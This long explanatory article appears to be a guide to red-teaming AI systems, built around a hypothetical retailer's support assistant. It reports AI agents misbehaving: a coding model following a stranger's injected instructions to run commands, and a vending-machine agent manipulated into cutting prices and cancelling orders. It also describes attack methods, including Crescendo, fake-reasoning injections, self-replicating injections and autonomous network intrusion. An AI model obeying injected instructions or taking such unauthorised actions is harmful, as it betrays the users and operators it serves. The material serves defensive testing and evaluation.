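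Cline removed the AI jobs and stopped using shared files in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job and code version. When it replaces credentials, it will test that the old ones no longer work.

The model should not have followed a stranger's instructions, but Cline had given it both the stranger's text and the power to run commands. Cline said this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine. The thief could use the stolen token to publish the release on 17 February only because Cline had also made an ordinary mistake and deleted the wrong token.

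### Whether the model is the target

In these incidents, the target was a company's documents, its customer records or the power to publish its software. The model was one way to reach the target in EchoLeak and Cline, and apparently irrelevant in Drift. Newcomers often assume that an AI red team's target is the model itself, but this is only sometimes true, for example when the fear is that someone will steal the model or that it will give dangerous advice.

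A security team could conclude from the same incidents that it can ignore the model, and there is a reasonable case for this. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. Testers could take this literally by replacing the model with a person who types the worst outputs they can think of and sees what the rest of the application allows. For the support assistant, that would be a quick way to find a missing delivery check or an account with too much access.

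But the retailer would not learn whether a customer could get the real model to produce those outputs, or how many tickets it would take, which it needs to know to decide which flaw to fix first. Cline's excessive access was a potential weakness, and Khan's tests showed that the title of a bug report was enough to exploit it.

Some decisions also can't be checked against a reliable record. A delivery record can show whether a parcel arrived, but not whether the vase inside was already broken. If the assistant judges that from the customer's description and photograph, the refund depends on the model, so the testers have to find out how easily a customer can fool it.

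## What automated tools find and what they leave to people

Finding out how easily a customer can fool the support assistant may take hundreds of tickets. Sending them by hand is tedious, but software can do it overnight. How much the retailer learns depends on how the software selects its attempts and determines which ones worked.

### The loop behind the tools

Most automated attack tools run a loop that begins with a goal, which a person normally sets. For the retailer, the goal could be a refund on a parcel recorded as delivered. A generator produces an attempt, here a ticket, and the tool sends it to the target, a test copy of the assistant. A scorer then judges whether the attempt reached the goal. Simple tools go on to the next ticket in a list whatever the result. More advanced ones give the generator the assistant's reply and the score, which it uses to write a better ticket.

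### Scanners and lists of known prompts

A scanner mostly replays tests that someone wrote in advance. One example is garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA that probes a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and information leaks. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) suggests garak for broad scans of a model and Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, for developers who want tests to run whenever they change their code. The comparison relies on the projects' own documents and announcements, so it doesn't show which tool finds more flaws.

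Known tests become less useful over time because developers can train their models on published attacks. Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model can resist adaptive attacks like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A scanner's tests also aren't written for the particular application. If the retailer ran a scanner on its assistant, it would learn how the assistant handles familiar attacks, but probably not that the refund function skips the delivery check, because whoever wrote the tests had never seen that function.

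Some companies call such a run a red-team exercise. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft would class it as closer to benchmarking, or measuring models on a common set of tests. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they measure only harms that people have already defined. To find out whether a persuasive model could run scams, Microsoft's red team jailbroke one, gave it information about persuasion tactics, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could speak with a victim.

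A list of prompts also leaves out the planning. OpenAI says its campaigns with outside red teamers start by setting the scope, choosing the testers and deciding which models they may access. The list is still useful after a red team has found an attack and the developers have fixed it, because they can add the attack to the list and rerun the whole list each time they change the model or the system prompt.

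### Frameworks that respond to the target

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, gives testers components for building their own attack loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues list its components as collections of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt (into an encoding, for instance), scorers, and automated versions of published attack strategies. One of these strategies is Crescendo, which gradually moves a conversation towards a forbidden answer, so the software has to read each reply before writing the next message. PyRIT can use one language model to write the attacks and another to judge the results.

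Microsoft built PyRIT because its red team had too many products to test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that adding this automation to what had been fully manual testing let the team find serious flaws faster and try many more techniques. They don't give figures for either improvement.

A framework can attack only what the tester connects it to. One that only sends messages to a chat window tests for failures that messages can cause, so it would have missed the outdated video component that Microsoft's testers found.

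### What the Crucible data show

Data from Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, provide some evidence on how much automation helps. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, users had to get a model to reveal a secret, such as a string in its system prompt. In others, the model had access to a database or could run commands. Users could type messages into a chat page or send them from a program.

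Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but many users kept trying. Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case and found that users eventually succeeded in 48.8% of cases. The success rate was 69.5% when users automated any of the work and 47.6% when they did it all by hand.

The users who automated their attacks probably differed from the rest, since writing a program to attack a practice chatbot takes some skill and a fair amount of interest. The comparison doesn't control for either. Only 347 cases involved automation, and the researchers had to infer which ones from users' behaviour. Their initial rules labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so someone who quit after three messages counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, so much of the advantage may come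 from trying more often.

Mulla and colleagues say people are also more likely to automate hard challenges, because easy ones aren't worth the effort. They think this bias may have exaggerated the gap, but it could also have narrowed it, since everyone does worse on hard challenges. Comparing users within each challenge avoids most of this problem, and automation had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges. This is better evidence than the overall averages, although some of the 25 results rest on only one or two automated successes.

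The researchers recommend that people look for promising approaches and leave the variations to software. In one of their examples, a program needed 614 variations to extract a protected table from a database chatbot. On another challenge, a person got the secret in 12 messages by presenting the request as a guessing game. But users who combined manual and automated sessions succeeded in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Many of the first group may have turned to automation after failing by hand, but the data still don't show that the combination works best.

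Most of the targets were old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Dreadnode sells automated red teaming. The study supports the modest conclusion that testers should automate attacks if they can, at least when the goal is clear and a program can check whether the attack worked.

### Mistaken scorers

Crucible could detect successful attacks because each challenge had a secret to find. The chatbot that printed its table on the 614th attempt did so after saying that the request was not permitted, so a scorer that looked for refusal phrases would have recorded another failure.

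False alarms are a problem too. Suppose the retailer's tool sends 10,000 tickets and 20 of them get a customer's address into a draft. If the scorer catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will report about 120 successes, of which about 100 are false, and someone has to read them all. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk about attacking a prompt filter with automated agents, lists sorting out false positives among the problems with machine-generated findings.

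The retailer can avoid much of this by scoring actions. A program can check whether the test payment system received a refund request or whether an invented customer's address appears in a draft. It is harder to check automatically whether a reply is cruel or whether chemistry instructions would work.

### GPT-Red

PyRIT uses existing models to write its attacks. OpenAI has trained models specifically for this purpose, including one it described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker that it trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

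GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing a failure, while the models defending against it earned them for resisting and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each training scenario had a threat model that defined what counted as success and what GPT-Red could control, such as an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file.

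OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of an earlier indirect-injection contest, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. The announcement omits the number of attempts and the amount of time each side had, and GPT-5.1 was no longer a recent model. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain by test conditions alone.

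GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and let it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A rule in the pricing software against selling below cost would have blocked the first two attacks, whatever the agent wrote. The support assistant's false refund is a similar harm, and some of the same ordinary controls would help there.

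OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on it. The 0.05% figure calls for some caution because the model had trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI says the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer and it did not simply refuse more requests.

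An early version of GPT-Red found that planting fake reasoning in the input worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, although contestants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had already used text that imitated a model's reasoning.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. The retailer therefore can't run it on the support assistant, and benefits only if it rents a model that OpenAI trained using GPT-Red.

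According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red is weak at long multi-turn attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and human testers still find things it misses. The weakness at multi-turn attacks is probably a limit of this model rather than of automation, since PyRIT already automates Crescendo, which is a multi-turn attack. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find variations on attacks that people invented.

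OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which work across many kinds of request. Experts and outside testers also searched for jailbreaks.

### Many attacks, few ideas

In September 2026, GPT-Red found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in a simulation copied the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. A search limited to one conversation would not have found this behaviour. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against the behaviour.

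A trained attack tool can also repeat the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

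The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers blame this partly on repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reword and reuse it, and its checks for variety measured only wording. The test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. But they saw the same pattern in three of the four set-ups.

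*PIPETTE* (2026) introduces a system that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It uses the security term "purple-teaming" for pairing attack with defence. The retrained models resisted ready-made injections more than 99.5% of the time on average, but attacks revised over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. A supplier that advertises thousands of successful test attacks may have found only a handful of flaws, so the retailer should ask how many different techniques those attacks represent.

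### AI attacks on a simulated company network

GPT-Red tests how models respond to hostile text. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) covers AI doing the more conventional part of a red team's work, breaking into a network. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute's earlier ranges had a weak route planted for models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route.

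Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the range. It built the network with SpecterOps, Van Tuyl's company, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models worked without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
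| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The AI Security Institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

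The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the models could avoid detection, which is a large part of what a red-team exercise measures.

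The limits are clearer in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

A model can now do much of the technical work of an intrusion for a few hundred dollars. A red team with access to such a model can look more cheaply for routes like the one in the Drift theft, through source code, cloud accounts and stored keys. The team would still have to keep the model within the rules of engagement. An attacker on a practice range can go anywhere without harming anyone, but the retailer's network connects to a payment company that never agreed to a test.

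### Microsoft's case for human judgement

In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues argued that tools like PyRIT should not replace people in red teaming. They thought red teams needed people to design attacks on whole systems, judge output on specialist subjects, assess how a reply might affect someone, and decide which risks to test.

The argument that designing attacks needs people has weakened most. The institute's models found their own way through a network with no planted route, and GPT-Red worked out how to manipulate a vending machine it had never seen in training. In both cases, people still built the simulation and defined success.

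Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team relied on human experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this finding needs testing again. Unreliable judgments often matter less in cybersecurity, where a tester can check whether an attack reached its target, than in weapons, where nobody can safely test a recipe. A red team could let a model give the first verdict and have an expert review a sample, including some of the replies the model passed as harmless.

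The argument about effects on people is stronger. When Microsoft's team tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. A model can apply such guidelines to thousands of conversations, but someone has to check whether the guidelines match how distressed people react. Microsoft also tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that their refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language of their post-training. But a translated test would miss any differences between countries in what people consider harmful.

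The newer results don't contradict the argument about choosing risks, because people made that choice in each test. OpenAI defined GPT-Red's goals, and the institute gave its models a network to break into. A current model could probably draft a sensible list of harms from the retailer's fraud records. But the retailer would still have to decide whether to spend its two weeks of testing on false refunds, which cost it money, or on leaked addresses, which could put a customer in danger.

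## How findings are measured, reported and fixed

A tester sends the support assistant a ticket containing a prompt injection, and the assistant requests a refund for a parcel that arrived safely. The tester sends the same ticket again, and the assistant refuses. Because the model picks its words partly at random, neither result shows how often the attack would work. The retailer needs that rate to decide how urgently to fix the flaw and, later, to check that the fix worked.

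### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, which grows quickly:

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
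| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

An injection that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail when a tester tries it once, but an attacker who sends it 100 times will probably succeed at least once. A single success proves that an attack can work, but it is also weak evidence of how often, since even an attack with a 5% success rate will sometimes work on the first try. The evidence is weaker still if the tester tried forty wordings and reported only the one that worked.

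When all n attempts at an attack fail, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate, p, at about 3/n. The bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%. An attack that works once in 200 attempts on average would still have a 22% chance of failing all 300.

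At best, a passed test puts an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks that the testers tried. It doesn't prove that the system is secure, though people often take it that way. If the testers sent one ticket 300 times, the limit applies only to that ticket, and a different wording might work every time.

Real attackers also break the independence assumption, because they learn from each reply and change the next attempt. Their chance of success can rise as they go, so a calculation based on their early failures will underestimate the risk. For example, the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had stopped nearly all fixed injections. The formula can also overestimate the risk if some targets are much harder than others, as the tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 suggested.

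### Comparing success rates

An attack that works on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. If one research group reports that 63% as its success rate, and another reports 20% for an attack it tried once per goal, the first attack looks three times as effective, even though the second is twenty times as likely to work on any single attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on mismatched comparisons like this one or on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to.

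*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a case in which changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The scoring method mattered as much. When the researchers repeated harmful requests unchanged, the success rate was 100% if they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 50% if a language model graded the replies. Reading the replies informally themselves, they estimated 42%. They don't know whether repetition brings out harmful answers that the model usually suppresses or produces more incoherent text that the grader wrongly scores as harmful. They recommend publishing a record of each attempt, along with failure rates for different numbers of attempts.

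Some harms can be seen only by measuring how often an output occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias with descriptions that didn't specify gender, such as "a secretary" and "a boss". They ran each prompt 50 times, since one picture of a male boss would not have shown bias, and labelled the pictures by hand.

Testers can also measure how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, though this doesn't mean they are immune.

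### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of tests, while a red team searches one application for a harm that matters to its owner. The share of attempts that succeed during the search means little in general, because testers drop failing ideas and pursue promising ones. Once they find a working attack, they can repeat it a few hundred times with the same wording and conditions to estimate how often it succeeds.

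Microsoft's red team leaves benchmarking on standard public datasets to partner teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues think red teaming and benchmarking complement each other, since the harms a red team discovers can become new benchmarks. A benchmark score might help the retailer with choosing a model to rent, but not with testing the refund function.

### What a usable report contains

A developer who reads "the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" can't reproduce the problem or judge how much it matters. Here is a fuller entry for the false refund, with invented figures:

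| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Test copy of the assistant, with the model version, system prompt and settings recorded; the tester acts as a customer |
| Attempts | One ticket sent 400 times, each in a new conversation, after 35 earlier drafts |
| Success rate | 12 refund requests reached the test payment system, or 3% (95% interval: roughly 2% to 5%) |
| Attack path | The ticket misleads the model, the refund function doesn't check delivery, and the service account pays |
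| Impact | Up to £200 per success; any customer can repeat it |
| Severity | High, because it needs no special access and the losses can add up |
| Suggested repair | A delivery check in the refund function, followed by a retest |

At a 3% success rate, a customer who sends 23 such tickets has an even chance of at least one refund. The 35 drafts indicate how much work the attack took to develop. Without the model version, nobody could tell whether a different result next month came from the repair or from an update by the AI company.

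Feffer and colleagues propose that public reports on red-teaming exercises should at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developers did about the findings, and what other tests the system went through. They also propose that testers name the major risks they knowingly left out, which would keep the retailer from assuming that a clean report on refunds also covers privacy.

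A red team writes its report partly to persuade. Sinha and colleagues make the team responsible for demonstrating the flaw and arguing fairly for the risk it poses, and the system's owner responsible for working with the team on a remedy. If a tester rates every finding critical, the ratings don't help the owner choose what to repair first.

### Scoring the request and the response

Severity is harder to judge when the harm is in what the model writes. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI grades conversations about hacking. Defenders and criminals need much of the same knowledge. For instance, a port scanner finds open entry points on a network, which a criminal could exploit or a security team could close.

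Graders give each conversation two scores. They rate the request before they see the model's reply, because the same prompt looks innocent after a harmless reply and malicious after a dangerous one. They then rate the reply by what the user would still have to do to cause harm. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

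The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A model that supplies a working scanner produces a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, and judge what the person asked for. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

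In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 such prompts against six models and used a language model to judge the answers. The worst model, an open-weight one (which anyone can download and run), gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Each model got the same fixed list of single messages, so this was a benchmark in Microsoft's sense, and its results are weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who keeps the conversation going. Oathout and colleagues advise also testing models as agents that write and run code, since attackers use them that way.

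### When a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

Engineers can usually reproduce a conventional software flaw, explain it and judge its severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces harmful text, testers often do not know how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the result harmful.

The last problem affects much of the research. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by the kind of risk they studied. Sixty-nine studied risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt purely with risks that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private data, and most of the rest covered both kinds. Testers often ask models for bomb-making instructions, which are partly available on Wikipedia. Giving them out still breaks the developer's rule and shows that the safeguard is weak, even if the answer itself adds little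 danger.

Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws privately, so they have to decide which flaws to pay for. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing one for security flaws. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are rude language and information that a search engine would easily find. A prompt injection qualifies if it works at least half the time and can hijack another user's agent to cause a harmful action or leak that user's sensitive data.

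That threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a criminal emailed 10,000 people an injection that worked 3% of the time, it would hijack about 300 agents. Reporters also need to make enough attempts to show that an injection meets the threshold. An injection with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least three times in five attempts about 16% of the time, but would almost never succeed 30 times in 50.

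OpenAI sometimes pays for jailbreaks when the potential harm is serious enough. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to find one universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety set. A prompt that succeeds on all ten is much better evidence of a broken safeguard than a single answer, which could be chance.

The larger published rewards are for conventional flaws. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the November changes to the security bounty more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI now pays more for high-quality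 reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when someone could exploit it and the damage it would cause.

### Generative Red Team 2

The 2024 DEF CON exercise, Generative Red Team 2, tested how a bounty might work for flaws that aren't conventional vulnerabilities. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes it from the organisers' side. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

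The participants had to show that OLMo did not behave as its documentation claimed, and the organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with unachievable claims. A panel judged whether each reported flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only the model's failures.

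Most participants tried to get past the safeguards, as hackers at DEF CON might be expected to do. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, often because they gave only one example of a known type of failure. A single bad output might be the result of a systematic problem or just luck. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and reserved the $500 reward for evidence of a wider flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel had stopped accepting single jailbreak prompts by the end of the day.

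This frustrated one participant, a security engineer who had relied on them. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation implied OLMo could give legal advice, and showed that the model readily did so, sometimes with invented content. The panel changed the documentation to exclude that use.

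The change may deter a careful lawyer, but the model will still answer someone who hasn't read the documentation. The exercise also needed a lot of labour. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review and doubt that the event would have worked without staff to help participants. A company with millions of users could not offer that help to everyone. Stricter entry rules, such as OpenAI's 50% threshold, are one way to reduce the work, but they exclude some real flaws.

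The programmes ask for different kinds of proof:

| Programme | Target | What the reporter has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional flaws in OpenAI's software | A vulnerability; a reliable demonstration can raise the reward |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other AI-specific abuse | For injections, harm to another user at least 50% of the time |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2025 | ChatGPT agent's biological and chemical safeguards | One prompt that works on all ten questions |
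| Generative Red Team 2, final rules | OLMo and its safety filter | For jailbreaks, a systematic departure from the documentation |

### Repairing an instance or limiting a class

The quickest fix for the false-refund ticket is to block its wording or train the model to resist it. That covers only one version of the request, and the next customer can phrase it differently.

Sinha and colleagues recommend keeping two records, as conventional security does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, while the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers individual flaws in particular products. Prompt injection would be recorded as a type of flaw and the retailer's refund ticket as one case of it, so fixing that case would not mean that prompt injection had been fixed.

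Sinha and colleagues compare such types to two old problems that nobody can fully patch. Spectre is a family of flaws in the design of modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other how to route internet traffic, is insecure by design, but too many networks depend on it to replace it. In both cases, engineers patch the attacks they can, make others harder to carry out, and add layers of defence. The comparison is encouraging because people still use processors and the internet despite these flaws. They also see an advantage for AI, which is not yet locked into insecure designs as internet routing is. That advantage may not last, because companies are quickly connecting models to their systems.

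Some research supports Microsoft's rule that a model given untrusted input may output anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work as evidence that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Training can make that prompt harder to find, so the aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, ideally by a wide margin. A fraudster will not spend a week on a trick that steals £200 once, but might if the same trick works every day afterwards.

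By that rule, the retailer's best repairs are outside the model. Under least privilege, the service account could refund an order to the card that paid for it, up to £200, and do nothing else. For the leaked-address attack, the document search could return only the ticket author's own cases. The assistant could then no longer draw on similar cases from other customers, so the retailer might prefer to strip names and addresses from old records before the search can reach them. Either change would keep other customers' addresses out of the model's input, so no wording in a ticket could extract them.

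Isolation separates the parts of a system that read untrusted text from the parts that can do damage. For example, the assistant could draft replies in a process with no connection to the payment system and pass only an order number to a separate program, which checks it.

The retailer can require a person to approve actions that a program can't check, such as refunding a customer who says a vase arrived broken. But an employee who has to review 200 refunds a day will start approving them without reading them, so it makes sense to let small, well-documented refunds through without review and have people check only the rest.

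A safeguard that looks like a hard limit can be just another request to the model. At Generative Red Team 2, a filter called WildGuard was supposed to catch harmful prompts and answers. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the filter didn't block anything itself. When it detected a problem, the software sent the prompt back to the model, OLMo, with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. McGregor and colleagues report that this made the system more susceptible to jailbreaks than they had expected. If the software had inserted a fixed refusal instead, OLMo would have had no part in the decision.

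Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to be contained much as buffer overflows were. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into a space than it can hold, letting an attacker take control. These flaws were a major problem in the early 2000s, and layered defences and safer design have since contained most of them. But programmers could also remove individual overflows by correcting the code, and nobody has an equivalent correction for a language model. It is therefore more plausible that defences will limit the damage from prompt injections than that they will prevent the injections themselves.

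### Retesting and disclosure

How much testing a repair needs depends on the repair. If the retailer changes only the system prompt, the testers have to measure the success rate again. The original ticket worked 3% of the time, so even if the change did nothing, there is a 22% chance that 50 repeats would all fail. It takes about 100 failures in a row to lower that chance to 5%, and about 300 to support a claim that the success rate is now below 1%. The testers should then try new wordings, because a fraudster would try them too.

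A delivery check in the refund function is ordinary code with no randomness. The testers can read it, test it on a few awkward cases such as a split delivery or a missing record, and be fairly confident in the result. This is another reason to prefer such repairs.

Rerunning the prompt engineer's 200 ordinary tickets after a repair helps check that the system still grants honest refunds. A repair that stops every false refund by refusing most honest ones has failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that mitigations can introduce new risks. They favour several rounds of attack and repair rather than one, and used this approach on Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

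If the ticket exploits a weakness in the rented model, other businesses using that model may have the same problem, and only the AI company can retrain it. Security researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. Sinha and colleagues think that disclosing flaws without a complete fix may require longer deadlines and involve more parties. Models with public weights are the hardest case because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

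Reporting a flaw can lead one company to address it while others still release models that have it. In 2023, Nasr and other researchers found a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data and told OpenAI. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and banned it in its terms of use, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after notifying the company. Sinha and colleagues note that Google later released models with the same weakness.

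### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk verged on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to protect. They examined six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON 2023. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. Only three resulted in published examples of that behaviour. None of the developers reported the full cost, and they often didn't say what they had fixed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems were gone.

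Time limits also affected the results. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only what companies had made public. A developer might have quietly fixed a serious flaw before releasing a model, which would be a reasonable outcome. They also found that, in every case, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly criticise how companies and regulators used the results.

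Some reporting has since improved. Anthropic has published attack success rates for single and repeated attempts. OpenAI has disclosed how much computing time it used to search for universal jailbreaks, and has compared one attack's success on an older and a newer model. FAR.AI tests competing developers' models under the same conditions. These changes partly answer the complaint about missing resources and unclear follow-up, at least for a few large companies. The complaint about scope has lasted longer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found that most efforts focused narrowly on technical flaws in models and were out of touch with what security teams had learned over decades.

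A buyer can guard against security theatre more directly. Feffer and colleagues want certain questions answered before and after a test, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for the repair. The retailer could decide in advance that a leaked address will delay the assistant's launch, and name the manager with the authority to delay it.

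## Which offensive-security skills carry over to AI systems

The retailer also has to decide whom to hire. A penetration tester who has spent ten years on websites and company networks may never have attacked a language model, and someone who jailbreaks chatbots for fun may never have tested a payment system. Much of a security tester's work consists of six skills: reconnaissance, web and identity testing, social engineering, exploit chaining (combining several flaws to reach a goal), tool writing and reporting. Testing the support assistant takes all six, but each also involves work that may be new to a security tester:

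| Skill | Familiar work | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finding which services the assistant calls | Learning what the model will refuse, and how firmly |
| Web and identity testing | Checking whether one customer's login opens another's case | Checking whether the assistant will fetch that case for the wrong person |
| Social engineering | Inventing a plausible reason for a refund | Finding wordings that work on a model and would only puzzle a person |
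| Exploit chaining | Using a stolen key to move from one system to the next | Planning a route in which one step works only some of the time |
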